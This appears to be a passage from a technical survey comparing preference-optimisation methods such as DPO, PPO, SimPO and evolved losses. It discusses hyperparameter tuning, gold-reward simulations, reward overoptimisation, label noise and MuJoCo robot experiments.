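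Tsai and colleagues show how to report a baseline that had little tuning. They studied Direct Nash Optimization, which repeatedly generates responses, has a stronger model rate them, and trains on the resulting pairs with the DPO loss. It raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. Two baselines, online DPO and the self-play method SPPO, finished at 29.9% and 31.3%, below the starting model. Despite the 15-point gap between Direct Nash Optimization and online DPO, Tsai and colleagues say they draw no conclusions about either baseline, because they tuned each one only by choosing between two learning rates.

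### PPO against DPO in 2024

Three papers from the first half of 2024 reached different conclusions about whether DPO had made PPO obsolete. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., February) argued that PPO was needlessly complicated and that REINFORCE and a close relative did better than both PPO and DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., April) concluded that well-tuned PPO was better. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., June) found that PPO had a small advantage, but that the quality of the preference data mattered more.

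Much of the disagreement arises because the comparisons held different things fixed. Ahrabian and colleagues summarise the evidence for PPO as a gain of about 10% when it has an ideal reward model, but about 1%, averaged over benchmarks, when PPO and DPO learn from the same data. The larger figure therefore mostly measures the value of better feedback. A team with an accurate reward, such as a program that checks answers, may have good reason to choose PPO, but a team with only a fixed set of preference pairs has much less reason to.

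Tuning matters too, and PPO has more to tune. Xu and colleagues traced PPO's success to details such as a large batch size and normalising the estimated advantage of each response. Spangher and colleagues consider the hyperparameter search in *Back to Basics* somewhat limited and make a similar criticism of the work by Ivison and colleagues, but their own grid left out the details that Xu and colleagues had found important. PPO trailed DPO by 10 to 11 points in that grid, but their version of DPO was online, so it didn't have the usual disadvantage of learning only from old responses.

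The later benchmark therefore supports only the narrower claim that PPO is a poor choice with 27 tries and a 2B model, and it doesn't refute the finding for well-tuned PPO. Someone with a small budget may care more about the narrower claim than about which algorithm wins after months of work.

### Combining settings or removing them

*RainbowPO* (Zhao et al., 2024) sorts the changes that variants make to DPO into seven components, such as length normalisation and the margin, and combines components in a single loss. Researchers can then test one change while holding the others fixed, which comparisons between named algorithms rarely do. However, this requires a larger search. With three values per hyperparameter, going from three hyperparameters to five raises the number of settings from 27 to 243.

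SimPER, a method from 2025, has no $\beta$, no $\gamma$ and no reference model. Its loss is the difference between the two probabilities per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}} = -\bar p(y_w) + \bar p(y_l)$$

The loss always lies between −1 and 1. The push on each response is proportional to its own probability per token, so the push away from the loser fades as the loser becomes unlikely. This limits how far training can drive the loser's probability down. A researcher with few runs can use the whole budget to tune the learning rate and repeat seeds. The baseline problem also shrinks, because later researchers have fewer ways to run the method badly.

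Even when a formula leaves out a setting, the best value for that setting still varies. ORPO's comparison term and ASFT had no $\beta$ either, and adding one to ASFT produced a 43-point gain, which shows how much a fixed constant can hurt performance. Gorbatovski and colleagues' best $\beta$ for DPO ranged from 0.003 to 0.1 across models and tasks. SimPER's form may suit more situations than ASFT's did, but only tests on many models and datasets could establish that. SimPER also still needs a learning rate, which changed Tsai and colleagues' win rates by 5 to 10 points.

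## Language experiments with simulated preferences and a known reward

Many of the difficulties so far come from the judge. Its random errors shrink the measured gaps between algorithms, and its biases can change their ranking. A simulation avoids both problems because the researcher picks a scoring function, the gold reward, and treats its scores as the truth in both training and testing.

### How the simulation works

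1. Choose a gold reward $r^*(x,y)$, usually a large reward model that someone has already trained on human judgements.
2. Have the SFT model write several responses to each prompt, and score them with the gold reward.
3. Turn the scores into labelled pairs. Either the higher-scoring response always wins, or a random draw picks the winner with the Bradley-Terry probability $\sigma(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2))$.
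4. Train each algorithm on the same labelled pairs.
5. Have each trained model answer new prompts, and grade the answers with the same gold reward.

Using a known reward both to label preferences and to grade outputs removes the cost of human labelling and any disagreement between labeller and grader. The grader is always right by definition, so the test needs far fewer prompts. Noise from prompts, decoding and training runs remains. The same design works for simulated robots, where the task supplies the reward.

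The simulation assumes that one consistent scoring function can stand in for people, and that the labels contain a realistic amount of noise. If the gold reward gives long answers too high a score, an algorithm that learns to write long answers will score too highly as well. The experiment can therefore show how well an algorithm optimises the given reward and when it over-optimises, but not whether people would like the result.

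### Gold reward and distance from the starting model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, to measure what happens when a language model trains too hard against an imperfect reward model. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs. They used these labelled pairs to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2B language model against these learned rewards, using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

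As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ for the distance from the starting model, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $a$ sets the initial gain and $b$ sets how quickly overoptimisation cancels it. The curves peak at $d = a/(2b)$ and $d = e^{a/b-1}$ respectively. Both formulas are empirical fits, and the second can't hold near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

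Larger learned reward models had a smaller $b$, so they tolerated more optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, so this is a rough minimum for a small-budget simulation of this kind. Quadrupling the amount of data helped, but repeating the same data four times didn't.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of data. The best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, and selecting it costs about $\log N$ nats of KL divergence. A budget of $K$ nats therefore buys a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data set a second limit, because $M$ comparisons contain information about at most $2M$ responses. Together these give

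$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the starting model than the data support brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size with a 70B gold reward model and learned reward models of 0.6B to 4B, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). Without label noise, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, though a line in $\log M$ fitted equally well for the smallest model. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 12%, so a small dataset may lose little of the attainable gain. But the best distance from the starting model grows with the data, so a $\beta$ tuned on a small dataset may be too high for a large one. They reweighted or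 selected existing responses instead of training a language model, so their results don't show whether DPO and its variants follow the same law.

### Why the point of comparison can reverse the order

Because gold reward rises and then falls, which algorithm scores higher can depend on where a researcher stops training. Suppose that two algorithms follow the first of Gao and colleagues' formulas, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ for algorithm A, and $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$ for algorithm B. As $d$ increases, A gains more at first but peaks sooner. Suppose also that $d$ grows by 0.5 per 100 training steps for A and by 1 for B.

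| Point of comparison | Gain of A | Gain of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL of 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |
| KL of 9 | 1.20 | 1.50 | B |
| Step 100 | 0.45 | 0.70 | B |
| Step 700 | 1.05 | 0.70 | A |
| Each at its own peak | 1.25 | 1.60 | B |

A leads at small KL divergences and B at large ones, but B leads early in training and A leads late. A paper that reported only one of the first four rows could name either algorithm the winner, depending on the row, even if its measurements were accurate.

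Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised, although matching it looks fairer than matching steps. PPO reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for a similar change in reward. A model can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without making the responses better or worse. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against learned reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak in gold reward.

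Plotting the whole curve for each algorithm is safer. If one algorithm is ahead at every KL divergence and at every step, the choice of stopping point doesn't matter. If the curves cross, comparing their peaks is useful in practice, provided users can find the peak. The researcher should choose each checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its score on another.

### Checking a simulation against people

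In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used commercial language models as simulated annotators and checked the results against those from people. They built 13 annotators from different models and prompts, and flipped 25% of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, compared with $300 from crowdworkers. Having people evaluate one model on 805 instructions cost another $242.

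AlpacaFarm started from LLaMA 7B and ran several methods twice, once with simulated labels and simulated grading, and once with human labels and human grading. The scores are win rates against OpenAI's Davinci003. Expert iteration trains the model on its own best-of-$n$ responses, and Binary FeedME trains it to imitate the winning response in each pair.

| Method | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
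|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO | 46.8 | not tested |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT, 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |

Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human rankings. This includes systems they didn't train, such as GPT-4 and the raw LLaMA model, which almost any judge could tell apart. Without them the correlation is 0.94, calculated from the six models in the table with both scores. Two of those six use no preference data. The simulated and human rankings put the other four, all preference methods, in the same order, which would happen by chance once in 24 tries.

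The human win rates of those four methods are at least 4 points apart, which is more than most gaps between DPO and its variants. DPO tied with PPO in the simulation and was not tested with human annotators. The results are decent evidence that simulated annotators can distinguish PPO from a weak baseline, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the same annotators could rank DPO against SimPO.

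The added label noise affected how the methods ranked. When Dubois and colleagues used a single GPT-4 prompt as the annotator, its labels were more consistent than people's, and overoptimisation disappeared. Best-of-1024 then looked much better than PPO, the opposite of the result with human annotators. Gold-reward experiments may also rank methods wrongly if they always mark the higher-scoring response as the winner, as Gao and colleagues did.

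A simulation that ranks algorithms well may still not produce a good model. In the simulation, PPO scored 10 points above the SFT model it started from. When people graded the PPO model trained on simulated labels, it won 43% of the time, against 44% for the SFT model. PPO trained on the more consistent labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and PPO trained on human labels won 55%. Good hyperparameters, including the strength of the KL penalty, also differed between simulated and human labels, so a researcher who moves from simulation to human data needs to tune again.

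Gao and colleagues point out that people may choose responses that only appear to match what they want. A simulation that treats the labels as the truth can't detect this, even if its labels agree with those of human labellers.

### Overoptimisation in DPO and its relatives

DPO has no separate reward model for the language model to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that the same curves would appear. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops training on a pair once the winner leads by a fixed margin. They trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, with seven values of $\beta$ for each algorithm.

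For all three algorithms, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a loose constraint (a low $\beta$), the 6.9B models did best after about a quarter of an epoch. IPO's KL divergence grew less at a given $\beta$, and its 6.9B version showed little or no decline in win rate. The 1B models reached the highest KL divergences, and their win rates began to fall almost at once. A comparison that trains a 1B model for a full epoch may therefore favour the algorithm that goes least far past its peak, even if another would do better on a larger model or with earlier stopping.

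Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their formula for best-of-$n$ sampling, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so it is unclear from these data which of the two applies.

This experiment had no gold reward. People labelled the pairs but GPT-4 Turbo graded the summaries, so part of the decline could reflect differences between human and model judgements. Each win rate comes from only 256 posts, with a standard error of about 3 points, but the decline appears across many settings, so chance probably doesn't explain the general pattern.

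Neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the win rate well, so a researcher has to generate and grade responses to find the peak. Rafailov and colleagues explain this with a small example. Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, and that the data contain two conflicting labels, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and one the reverse. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probabilities, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives them equal probabilities. The loss is therefore the same whether the trained model gives them 50% each or gives almost all the probability to $y_3$, which nobody has judged.

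### A comparison with a 340-billion-parameter judge

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest comparison of this kind. The researchers, at Nvidia, used Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, as the gold reward. They first trained 8B and 70B Llama 3 models with SFT on 100,000 responses from another Nvidia model. For the preference data, they sampled several responses from the SFT model to each of 120,000 real user prompts. They used the highest-scoring response as the winner and a random other one as the loser.

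They also proposed a family of losses, RPO, that use the size of the gold reward gap as well as its direction. With $\Delta r^*$ for the gap between the two responses and $h$ for the difference of log-ratios in the DPO loss, one version is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO-KL}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(\eta\,\Delta r^*)\,\big\|\,\sigma(\beta h)\big)$$

where each $\sigma$ is the probability that the first response wins, and $\eta$ scales the reward. If the gap is infinite, this becomes the DPO loss. A second version penalises the squared difference between $\beta h$ and $\eta\,\Delta r^*$. Its online form, with several responses per prompt, is equivalent to REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each response's reward with the average of the others.

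Sun and colleagues tuned the algorithms on 1,024 validation prompts and kept the checkpoint with the highest gold reward, so the results show each algorithm near its best. The table gives win rates over the SFT model on 1,024 other user prompts. The 8B figures are averages of three runs with 95% intervals, and each 70B figure comes from one run.

| Algorithm | Source of feedback | 8B (%) | 70B (%) |
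|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed pairs | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 81.7 |
| SimPO | Fixed pairs | 71.6 ± 1.1 | 79.6 |
| RPO-KL | Fixed pairs | 69.1 ± 1.5 | 78.7 |
| KTO | Fixed pairs | 65.8 ± 3.0 | 68.9 |
| RPO-squared | Fixed pairs | 63.3 ± 1.3 | 72.1 |
| RPO-KL, online | Gold reward | 78.6 ± 0.1 | 85.7 |
| RLOO | Gold reward | 77.9 ± 0.5 | 78.5 |
| RPO-KL, online | Learned reward | 57.3 ± 1.6 | 52.9 |
| RLOO | Learned reward | 57.3 ± 1.2 | 52.6 |

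Among the offline algorithms, DPO, SimPO and RPO-KL did about equally well, and KTO and RPO-squared did worse at both sizes. SimPO had a slightly higher average gold reward than DPO at 8B but a lower one at 70B. On a second test set, the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, the two were nearly tied at 8B (72.0% for SimPO and 71.6% for DPO), but DPO led by 82.2% to 77.0% at 70B. Noise from the prompts is too small to explain that last gap, but with only one run each, variation between runs could account for part of it.

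The largest differences came from the source of feedback. With the same loss, online training beat offline training when it could query the gold reward, though RLOO at 70B still did worse than offline DPO. The gold reward gives an online algorithm far more information than fixed pairs do. However, using the same reward for training and evaluation means the test can't reveal overoptimisation. Sun and colleagues then replaced the gold reward in training with a reward model trained on the preference pairs. The learned reward kept rising while the gold reward fell, and both online algorithms did much worse than DPO. Whether online training beats offline training therefore depends on the quality of the reward model, at least when researchers train it as simply as Sun and colleagues did.

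Training for more rounds helped more than changing the loss. In each round, the latest model wrote new responses, the gold reward labelled them, and training continued from that model. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the 8B model trained with offline DPO had a win rate of 68.6% after one round and 84.5% after three. The 70B model's win rate with online RPO-KL rose from 85.5% after one round to 93.8% after three, and the offline version reached 92.2% after three. Using four responses per prompt instead of two made little difference offline.

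The gold reward also gave clearer measurements than a public benchmark. It rose steadily during a DPO run, while MT-Bench scores fluctuated. But even with a perfect judge, the ranking of models can depend on the test prompts. Models trained on real user prompts scored higher than models trained on synthetic prompts when tested on user prompts (70.5% to 67.3%), but lower on the AlpacaEval prompts (71.6% to 73.3%).

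Sun and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of RPO-KL, online when a strong reward model or an automatic checker is available and offline when people can label new data each round. The results support repeated rounds but not the choice of RPO-KL over DPO for offline training, because DPO had the higher win rate on user prompts at both model sizes, even though it learned only which response was better. The case for RPO-KL online is stronger. At 70B, its gold reward rose faster than RLOO's while its KL divergence rose more slowly, so the choice of stopping point can't explain its lead. Several RLOO runs also crashed.

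### Cleaning the data can change the winner

In a simulation, every algorithm learns from labels that fit the gold reward. Real datasets contain mistakes, and removing them can affect algorithms differently. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data and tested two with eight algorithms on four datasets. Majority voting removes a pair if more than half of six reward models prefer the losing response. Complexity selection keeps the 6,000 prompts that a tagging model gives the most topics and tasks. A separate 8B reward model graded the trained Llama 3 8B models, so the labeller and the grader were different.

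The table shows the algorithm with the highest average reward in each case.

| Dataset | Original data | Majority voting | Complexity selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | DPO | DPO | IPO |
| UltraFeedback | DPO | ORPO | DPO |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | DPO | DPO | DPO |
| HelpSteer2 | CPO | ORPO | ORPO |

Majority voting changed the winner on three of the four datasets. On UltraFeedback, it raised ORPO's reward from 4.04 to 6.51, but DPO's only from 4.11 to 4.25. On HelpSteer2, CPO fell from first place to last.

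Yeh and Li suggest that algorithms designed to tolerate noise gain less from cleaning the data, but their experiment can't rule out other explanations. All eight algorithms used the same learning rate and a $\beta$ of 0.1, and they report no repeated runs. Cleaning also shortens training. One epoch on Anthropic-HH takes about 2,500 updates with the original 160,800 pairs and fewer than 100 with 6,000. An algorithm that overshoots on the full dataset could improve after cleaning only because it stops earlier. Training on a random subset of the same size would test this.

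The drop in CPO's performance also depends on the grader. Its average reward on HelpSteer2 fell from 6.92 to 4.31 after majority voting, but GPT-4o judged the cleaned version equal or better on 70.5% of prompts. Yeh and Li re-scored the cleaning methods with two other reward models, but only for models trained with DPO. Extending this to all eight algorithms would mean scoring their responses again, without any new training.

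## Leaving language out: tests on simulated robots

The simulations with a gold reward removed the human judge, but each run still trained a language model. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) compared the same algorithms without a language model, using simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in reinforcement learning research. The simulator supplies the true reward, and runs take little enough compute to repeat 25 times per condition.

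### A robot that must stop using one leg

The losses apply to simulated robots almost unchanged. The robot's starting state replaces the prompt, and a trajectory, here 1,000 steps of movement, replaces the response. The probability of a trajectory depends on the probabilities of its actions, just as the probability of a response depends on the probabilities of its tokens.

The main task uses Ant, a simulated robot with four legs. Alfano and colleagues trained one agent to walk forward normally, which earned it a reward of 6,000. They then created a variant called Three-legged-ant, which heavily penalises the use of the fourth leg. The same agent earns only 1,700 there. A second agent, trained on the variant from the start, earns 3,900 and serves as the target. Preference optimisation starts from the first agent and has to teach it the new gait from comparisons alone.

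Fine-tuning a language model poses a similar problem. The model can already write, and training should change how it writes without destroying that ability. A penalty for moving away from the reference model also makes sense only if that model is worth staying close to, and an untrained robot's policy isn't.

The training data are 1,280 pairs of trajectories, each pair starting from the same state. A simulated judge picks the winner of each pair using Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from the true rewards. In the clean dataset, one trajectory comes from the target agent and the other from the four-legged walker. For the noisy datasets, Alfano and colleagues flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. For the mixed-quality dataset, they chose the agent for each trajectory at random, so in about a quarter of the pairs both trajectories come from the four-legged walker and even the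 winner is poor.

Alfano and colleagues trained agents with each algorithm for 12 epochs and tuned its hyperparameters separately for each dataset. The table gives the average reward of 25 agents, with standard errors. CPO is DPO without the reference model but with an added SFT term, which trains the policy to imitate the winner.

| Algorithm | Clean | Mixed quality | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
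|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 3683 ± 78 | 3117 ± 185 | 2314 ± 752 | −3828 ± 341 |
| IPO | 3618 ± 44 | 2937 ± 85 | 3162 ± 66 | 1133 ± 115 |
| DPO | 3528 ± 58 | 2766 ± 89 | 3082 ± 80 | 1519 ± 140 |
| CPO | 3450 ± 55 | 2322 ± 208 | 2967 ± 58 | 2000 ± 35 |
| SFT on winners | 3287 ± 62 | 2344 ± 40 | 2733 ± 45 | 2049 ± 33 |
| ORPO | 3087 ± 322 | 2500 ± 71 | 2841 ± 50 | 1953 ± 37 |

SimPO has the highest average on clean data but by far the lowest when 30% of labels are flipped. Plain imitation does best at that noise level. A benchmark with a single, unknown level of label noise could not have shown this change in ranking.

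These error bars measure run-to-run noise, which most language experiments leave out. A standard error of 58 over 25 agents means that the scores of individual DPO agents have a standard deviation of about 290 points. With two algorithms this noisy, the true gap must be roughly 230 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. That is about a tenth of the difference in score between the four-legged walker and the target. SimPO's standard error of 752 at 10% noise implies a standard deviation of nearly 3,800 points, so some agents must have learned well while others failed badly.

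Two other scores suggest that something besides the loss was affecting the results. R-DPO adds a correction for the difference in length between winner and loser. Since every trajectory has 1,000 steps, the correction is zero and R-DPO should be identical to DPO. Yet it scored 2606 on clean data, more than 900 points below DPO, and that gap must come from the settings or the code. KTO scored about 1,500 in every condition where Alfano and colleagues report it, which is less than the agent earned before any training. Because length never varies, the task also can't test how algorithms handle long responses, one of the main ways they differ on language.

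### Why imitation protects against flipped labels

SFT ignores the losers, so a flipped label harms it only by putting a bad trajectory among the examples to imitate. Its score closely follows the share of winners that came from the target agent:

| Dataset | Winners from the target agent | SFT score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 3287 |
| 10% flipped | 90% | 2733 |
| 20% flipped | 80% | 2345 |
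| Mixed quality | 75% | 2344 |
| 30% flipped | 70% | 2049 |

A comparison loss is more vulnerable to wrong labels, because it gives the most weight to pairs where the agent's ranking disagrees with the label. Once an agent has learned the task, those are mostly the mislabelled pairs. DPO, for example, weights each pair by $\sigma(-\beta h)$. If the agent favours the better trajectory by $\beta h = 2$, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.12 and a flipped pair 0.88. The flipped pairs then supply 45% of the total weight if 10% of the labels are wrong, and 76% if 30% are wrong.

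This alone would only undo some of the learning, but SimPO's agents ended up thousands of points below the four-legged walker, so they must have been moving in ways that neither source agent did. A likely reason is a weakness that Rafailov and colleagues illustrated for DPO, where both trajectories can become improbable while the agent drifts towards behaviour that isn't in the data. An SFT term keeps raising the probability of recorded trajectories, which show a robot that can walk even when they are mislabelled.

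Alfano and colleagues say SimPO fell because it had neither an SFT term nor an SFT stage. But they also list it with DPO, IPO and R-DPO among the algorithms that ran for two epochs after ten epochs of SFT. If SimPO did have that stage, its lack of a reference model is the more likely cause, because DPO and IPO had the same SFT stage and fell much less.

Work on language models has instead dealt with label noise by weighting the preference pairs. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) analyses how wrong labels shift the optimum of the DPO loss, and trains a small network to set each pair's weight. It reports gains over several noise-resistant versions of DPO at medium and high noise.

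### A family of losses that contains DPO and ORPO

The robots also made it possible to search for new losses automatically. Alfano and colleagues built a set of candidates by generalising the derivation of DPO, replacing the KL penalty with a Bregman divergence, one of a broader class of distance measures used in the optimisation method mirror descent. Each divergence in the class is defined by an increasing function $f$. When $f = \log$, the penalty is the KL divergence, and when $f$ is linear, it is a squared difference between probabilities.

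The slope of the penalty with respect to one trajectory's probability is $f(\pi(y)) - f(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. At the optimum, moving probability from one trajectory to another can't improve the objective, so the reward minus $\beta$ times this slope must be the same constant $c$ for every trajectory from a given starting state:

$$r(y) = \beta\big[f(\pi^*(y)) - f(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))\big] + c$$

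The constant cancels when two rewards are subtracted, just as $Z(x)$ did for DPO. Putting the difference through an outer function $g$ gives a loss for use after SFT:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{two-stage}} = -g\Big(\beta\big[f(\pi_\theta(y_w)) - f(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)) - f(\pi_\theta(y_l)) + f(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l))\big]\Big)$$

With $f = \log$ and $g = \log\sigma$, this is DPO. If the reference model gives every trajectory the same probability, its two terms cancel. Adding an imitation term $\psi$ then gives a loss that needs no separate SFT stage:

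$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{one-stage}} = -\psi(\pi_\theta(y_w)) - \lambda\,g\big(f(\pi_\theta(y_w)) - f(\pi_\theta(y_l))\big)$$

ORPO is the case where $\psi$ is the logarithm, $f$ is the log-odds and $g$ is again $\log\sigma$, except that ORPO uses per-token probabilities. Alfano and colleagues call the whole family Mirror Preference Optimization (MPO).

### Evolving a loss

Choosing $\psi$, $f$ and sometimes $g$ means finding good values for the parameters that describe their shapes. Call these $\zeta$, and let $F(\zeta)$ be the true reward of an agent trained with the resulting loss. Alfano and colleagues used evolution strategies, which work as follows:

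1. Make small random changes $\epsilon$ to the current parameters, in both directions, to produce 256 slightly different losses.
2. Train an agent with each loss on the same preference data.
3. Measure each agent's true reward in the simulator.
4. Estimate which direction improves the reward, using the average of $\frac{\epsilon}{2s}\big[F(\zeta + s\epsilon) - F(\zeta - s\epsilon)\big]$, where $s$ is the size of the changes.
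5. Move the parameters in that direction and start again.

Ordinary gradient descent would have to differentiate through thousands of training updates, which takes more memory than is practical. Cutting the calculation short saves memory but biases the gradient. Evolution strategies don't need this calculation because they use only the final scores.

However, the search on Ant ran for 256 rounds and trained 65,536 agents to find one loss. At the speed and price of Li's DPO runs, training that many language models would cost about 13,000 dollars at 0.5B and roughly 1.2 million dollars at 7B, not counting evaluation. Alfano and colleagues ran several searches like the one on Ant and list only four mid-range GPUs for their experiments.

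A search that tests losses on language models themselves has to be far more selective about which ones it tries. In 2024, *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* described a search in which a language model writes the code for a new loss, receives its performance results, and proposes another. The best loss it found, DiscoPOP, blends a logistic and an exponential loss. Because the search measures candidates on language tasks, its results don't depend on a simulated robot being a good proxy for a language model.

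### What the search found

With $g$ fixed at $\log\sigma$, the search mostly rediscovered existing algorithms. The two-stage version returned DPO, which suggests that the KL penalty is hard to improve on within this family. The one-stage version always returned a form of CPO with different coefficients.

Those coefficients complicate the account of why SFT helps. Alfano and colleagues say that the search gave the imitation term a low weight on noisy data and a high weight on mixed-quality data, the reverse of what we would expect if imitation were the main protection against noise. With 30% of labels flipped, the loss found at 10% noise still scored 3279, while the loss found on mixed-quality data fell to −3967. The noise-trained loss also had a higher $\beta$, which makes the comparison term's gradient shrink sooner once a pair is ranked correctly, and this may matter as much as imitation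 does.

Scores were highest when the search could also change $g$. The best loss, evolved at 30% noise, scored 3,931 on clean data, level with the target agent. With 30% of labels flipped, it scored 3,417, while no human-designed algorithm reached 2,100. This loss relies on imitation alone when the agent assigns the loser a higher probability than the winner, and it pushes harder as the winner's lead grows. DPO does the opposite, so flipped labels affect the evolved loss much less.

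The loss evolved on mixed-quality data also keeps pushing. With $\Delta = \log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l)$ for the winner's lead, Alfano and colleagues simplify the quantity it maximises to

$$0.82\log\pi_\theta(y_w) + 1.7\Delta + 0.33\Delta^2 + 0.36\Delta^3$$

The slope of the comparison part is 1.7 when the two trajectories are tied and 7.3 at a lead of 2.

A comparison of three human-designed losses supports the idea that training on a pair shouldn't stop once the winner is ahead. RRHF stops as soon as the winner leads, and SLiC stops when the lead reaches a fixed margin. Alfano and colleagues added a linear loss that never stops. On clean data, RRHF scored 2789, SLiC 3255 and the linear loss 3774. The order was the same on mixed-quality data and at every level of noise.

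The comparison strongly favoured the evolved losses over the human-designed ones, though. The search that produced them trained tens of thousands of agents and used the true reward from the same task on which the losses were later tested. Their scores therefore show what a loss can achieve when it is designed for this robot, but are weak evidence of a better general algorithm.

### From robots to language models

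Alfano and colleagues combined two of these lessons, imitate first and keep optimising, in a loss they wrote by hand. They call it TA-MPO, for temporally aware MPO. With $t$ running from 0 to 1 over training, it maximises

$$(1-\alpha(t))\log\pi_\theta(y_w) + \alpha(t)\log\sigma\big(\beta[\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l)] - \gamma\big)$$

The weight $\alpha$ moves training from imitation to comparison. The tests used three schedules for $\alpha$: $t$, $t^2$ and a steep S-curve, $\sigma(20(t-0.75))$, which makes most of the switch around three quarters of the way through training.

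They trained Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA on two datasets of about 7,000 pairs, DPO-Mix and Capybara. They then tested the models against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The table gives raw win rates, with length-controlled win rates in brackets.

| Algorithm | Gemma, DPO-Mix (%) | Gemma, Capybara (%) | Mistral, DPO-Mix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 27.4 (21.5) | 28.2 (24.2) | 28.0 (21.1) |
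| CPO | 28.9 (21.9) | 29.2 (25.3) | 31.0 (21.7) |
| SimPO | 32.5 (25.8) | 27.3 (23.6) | 28.1 (22.6) |
| DPO | 30.7 (31.0) | 37.9 (32.8) | 32.8 (29.5) |
| TA-MPO, $t$ | 31.5 (25.0) | 34.2 (30.0) | 39.6 (30.4) |
| TA-MPO, $t^2$ | 27.8 (23.2) | 33.4 (29.6) | 36.6 (27.7) |
| TA-MPO, S-curve | 35.4 (29.1) | 39.4 (33.8) | 41.6 (30.6) |

TA-MPO with the S-curve has the highest raw win rate in all three columns and the highest length-controlled win rate in two. Its raw leads over the best older algorithm are 2.9, 1.5 and 8.8 points. The published standard errors of the raw win rates, 1.6 to 1.7 points, match the formula for 805 prompts, so they account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. If retraining adds as much noise as it did for SimPO in Cho and colleagues' experiment, only the 8.8-point lead is clearly larger than chance would produce. The S-curve is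 also the best of three schedules on the same test.

The learning rate and $\beta$ were not tuned for any algorithm. SimPO ran at a $\beta$ of 0.05, although its inventors recommend at least 2. DPO and SimPO had three epochs of SFT and then one epoch of preference optimisation at a learning rate of 5e-7. TA-MPO's S-curve follows nearly the same schedule, since three quarters of four epochs is three epochs, but TA-MPO used a learning rate of 5e-5 throughout, a hundred times higher. Some of its advantage over SimPO may therefore come from the learning rate. Running SimPO's last epoch at several learning rates would test this.

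Alfano and colleagues also tested the lessons separately on Gemma and concluded that each one transfers, but the raw win rates are mixed. Raising SimPO's margin $\gamma$ from 0 to 10, which keeps the pressure on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, increased the win rate from 30.5% to 33.6% on DPO-Mix but left it at about 27.5% on Capybara. Adding an SFT term raised the win rate by 7.6 points on Capybara and lowered it by 0.3 points on DPO-Mix.

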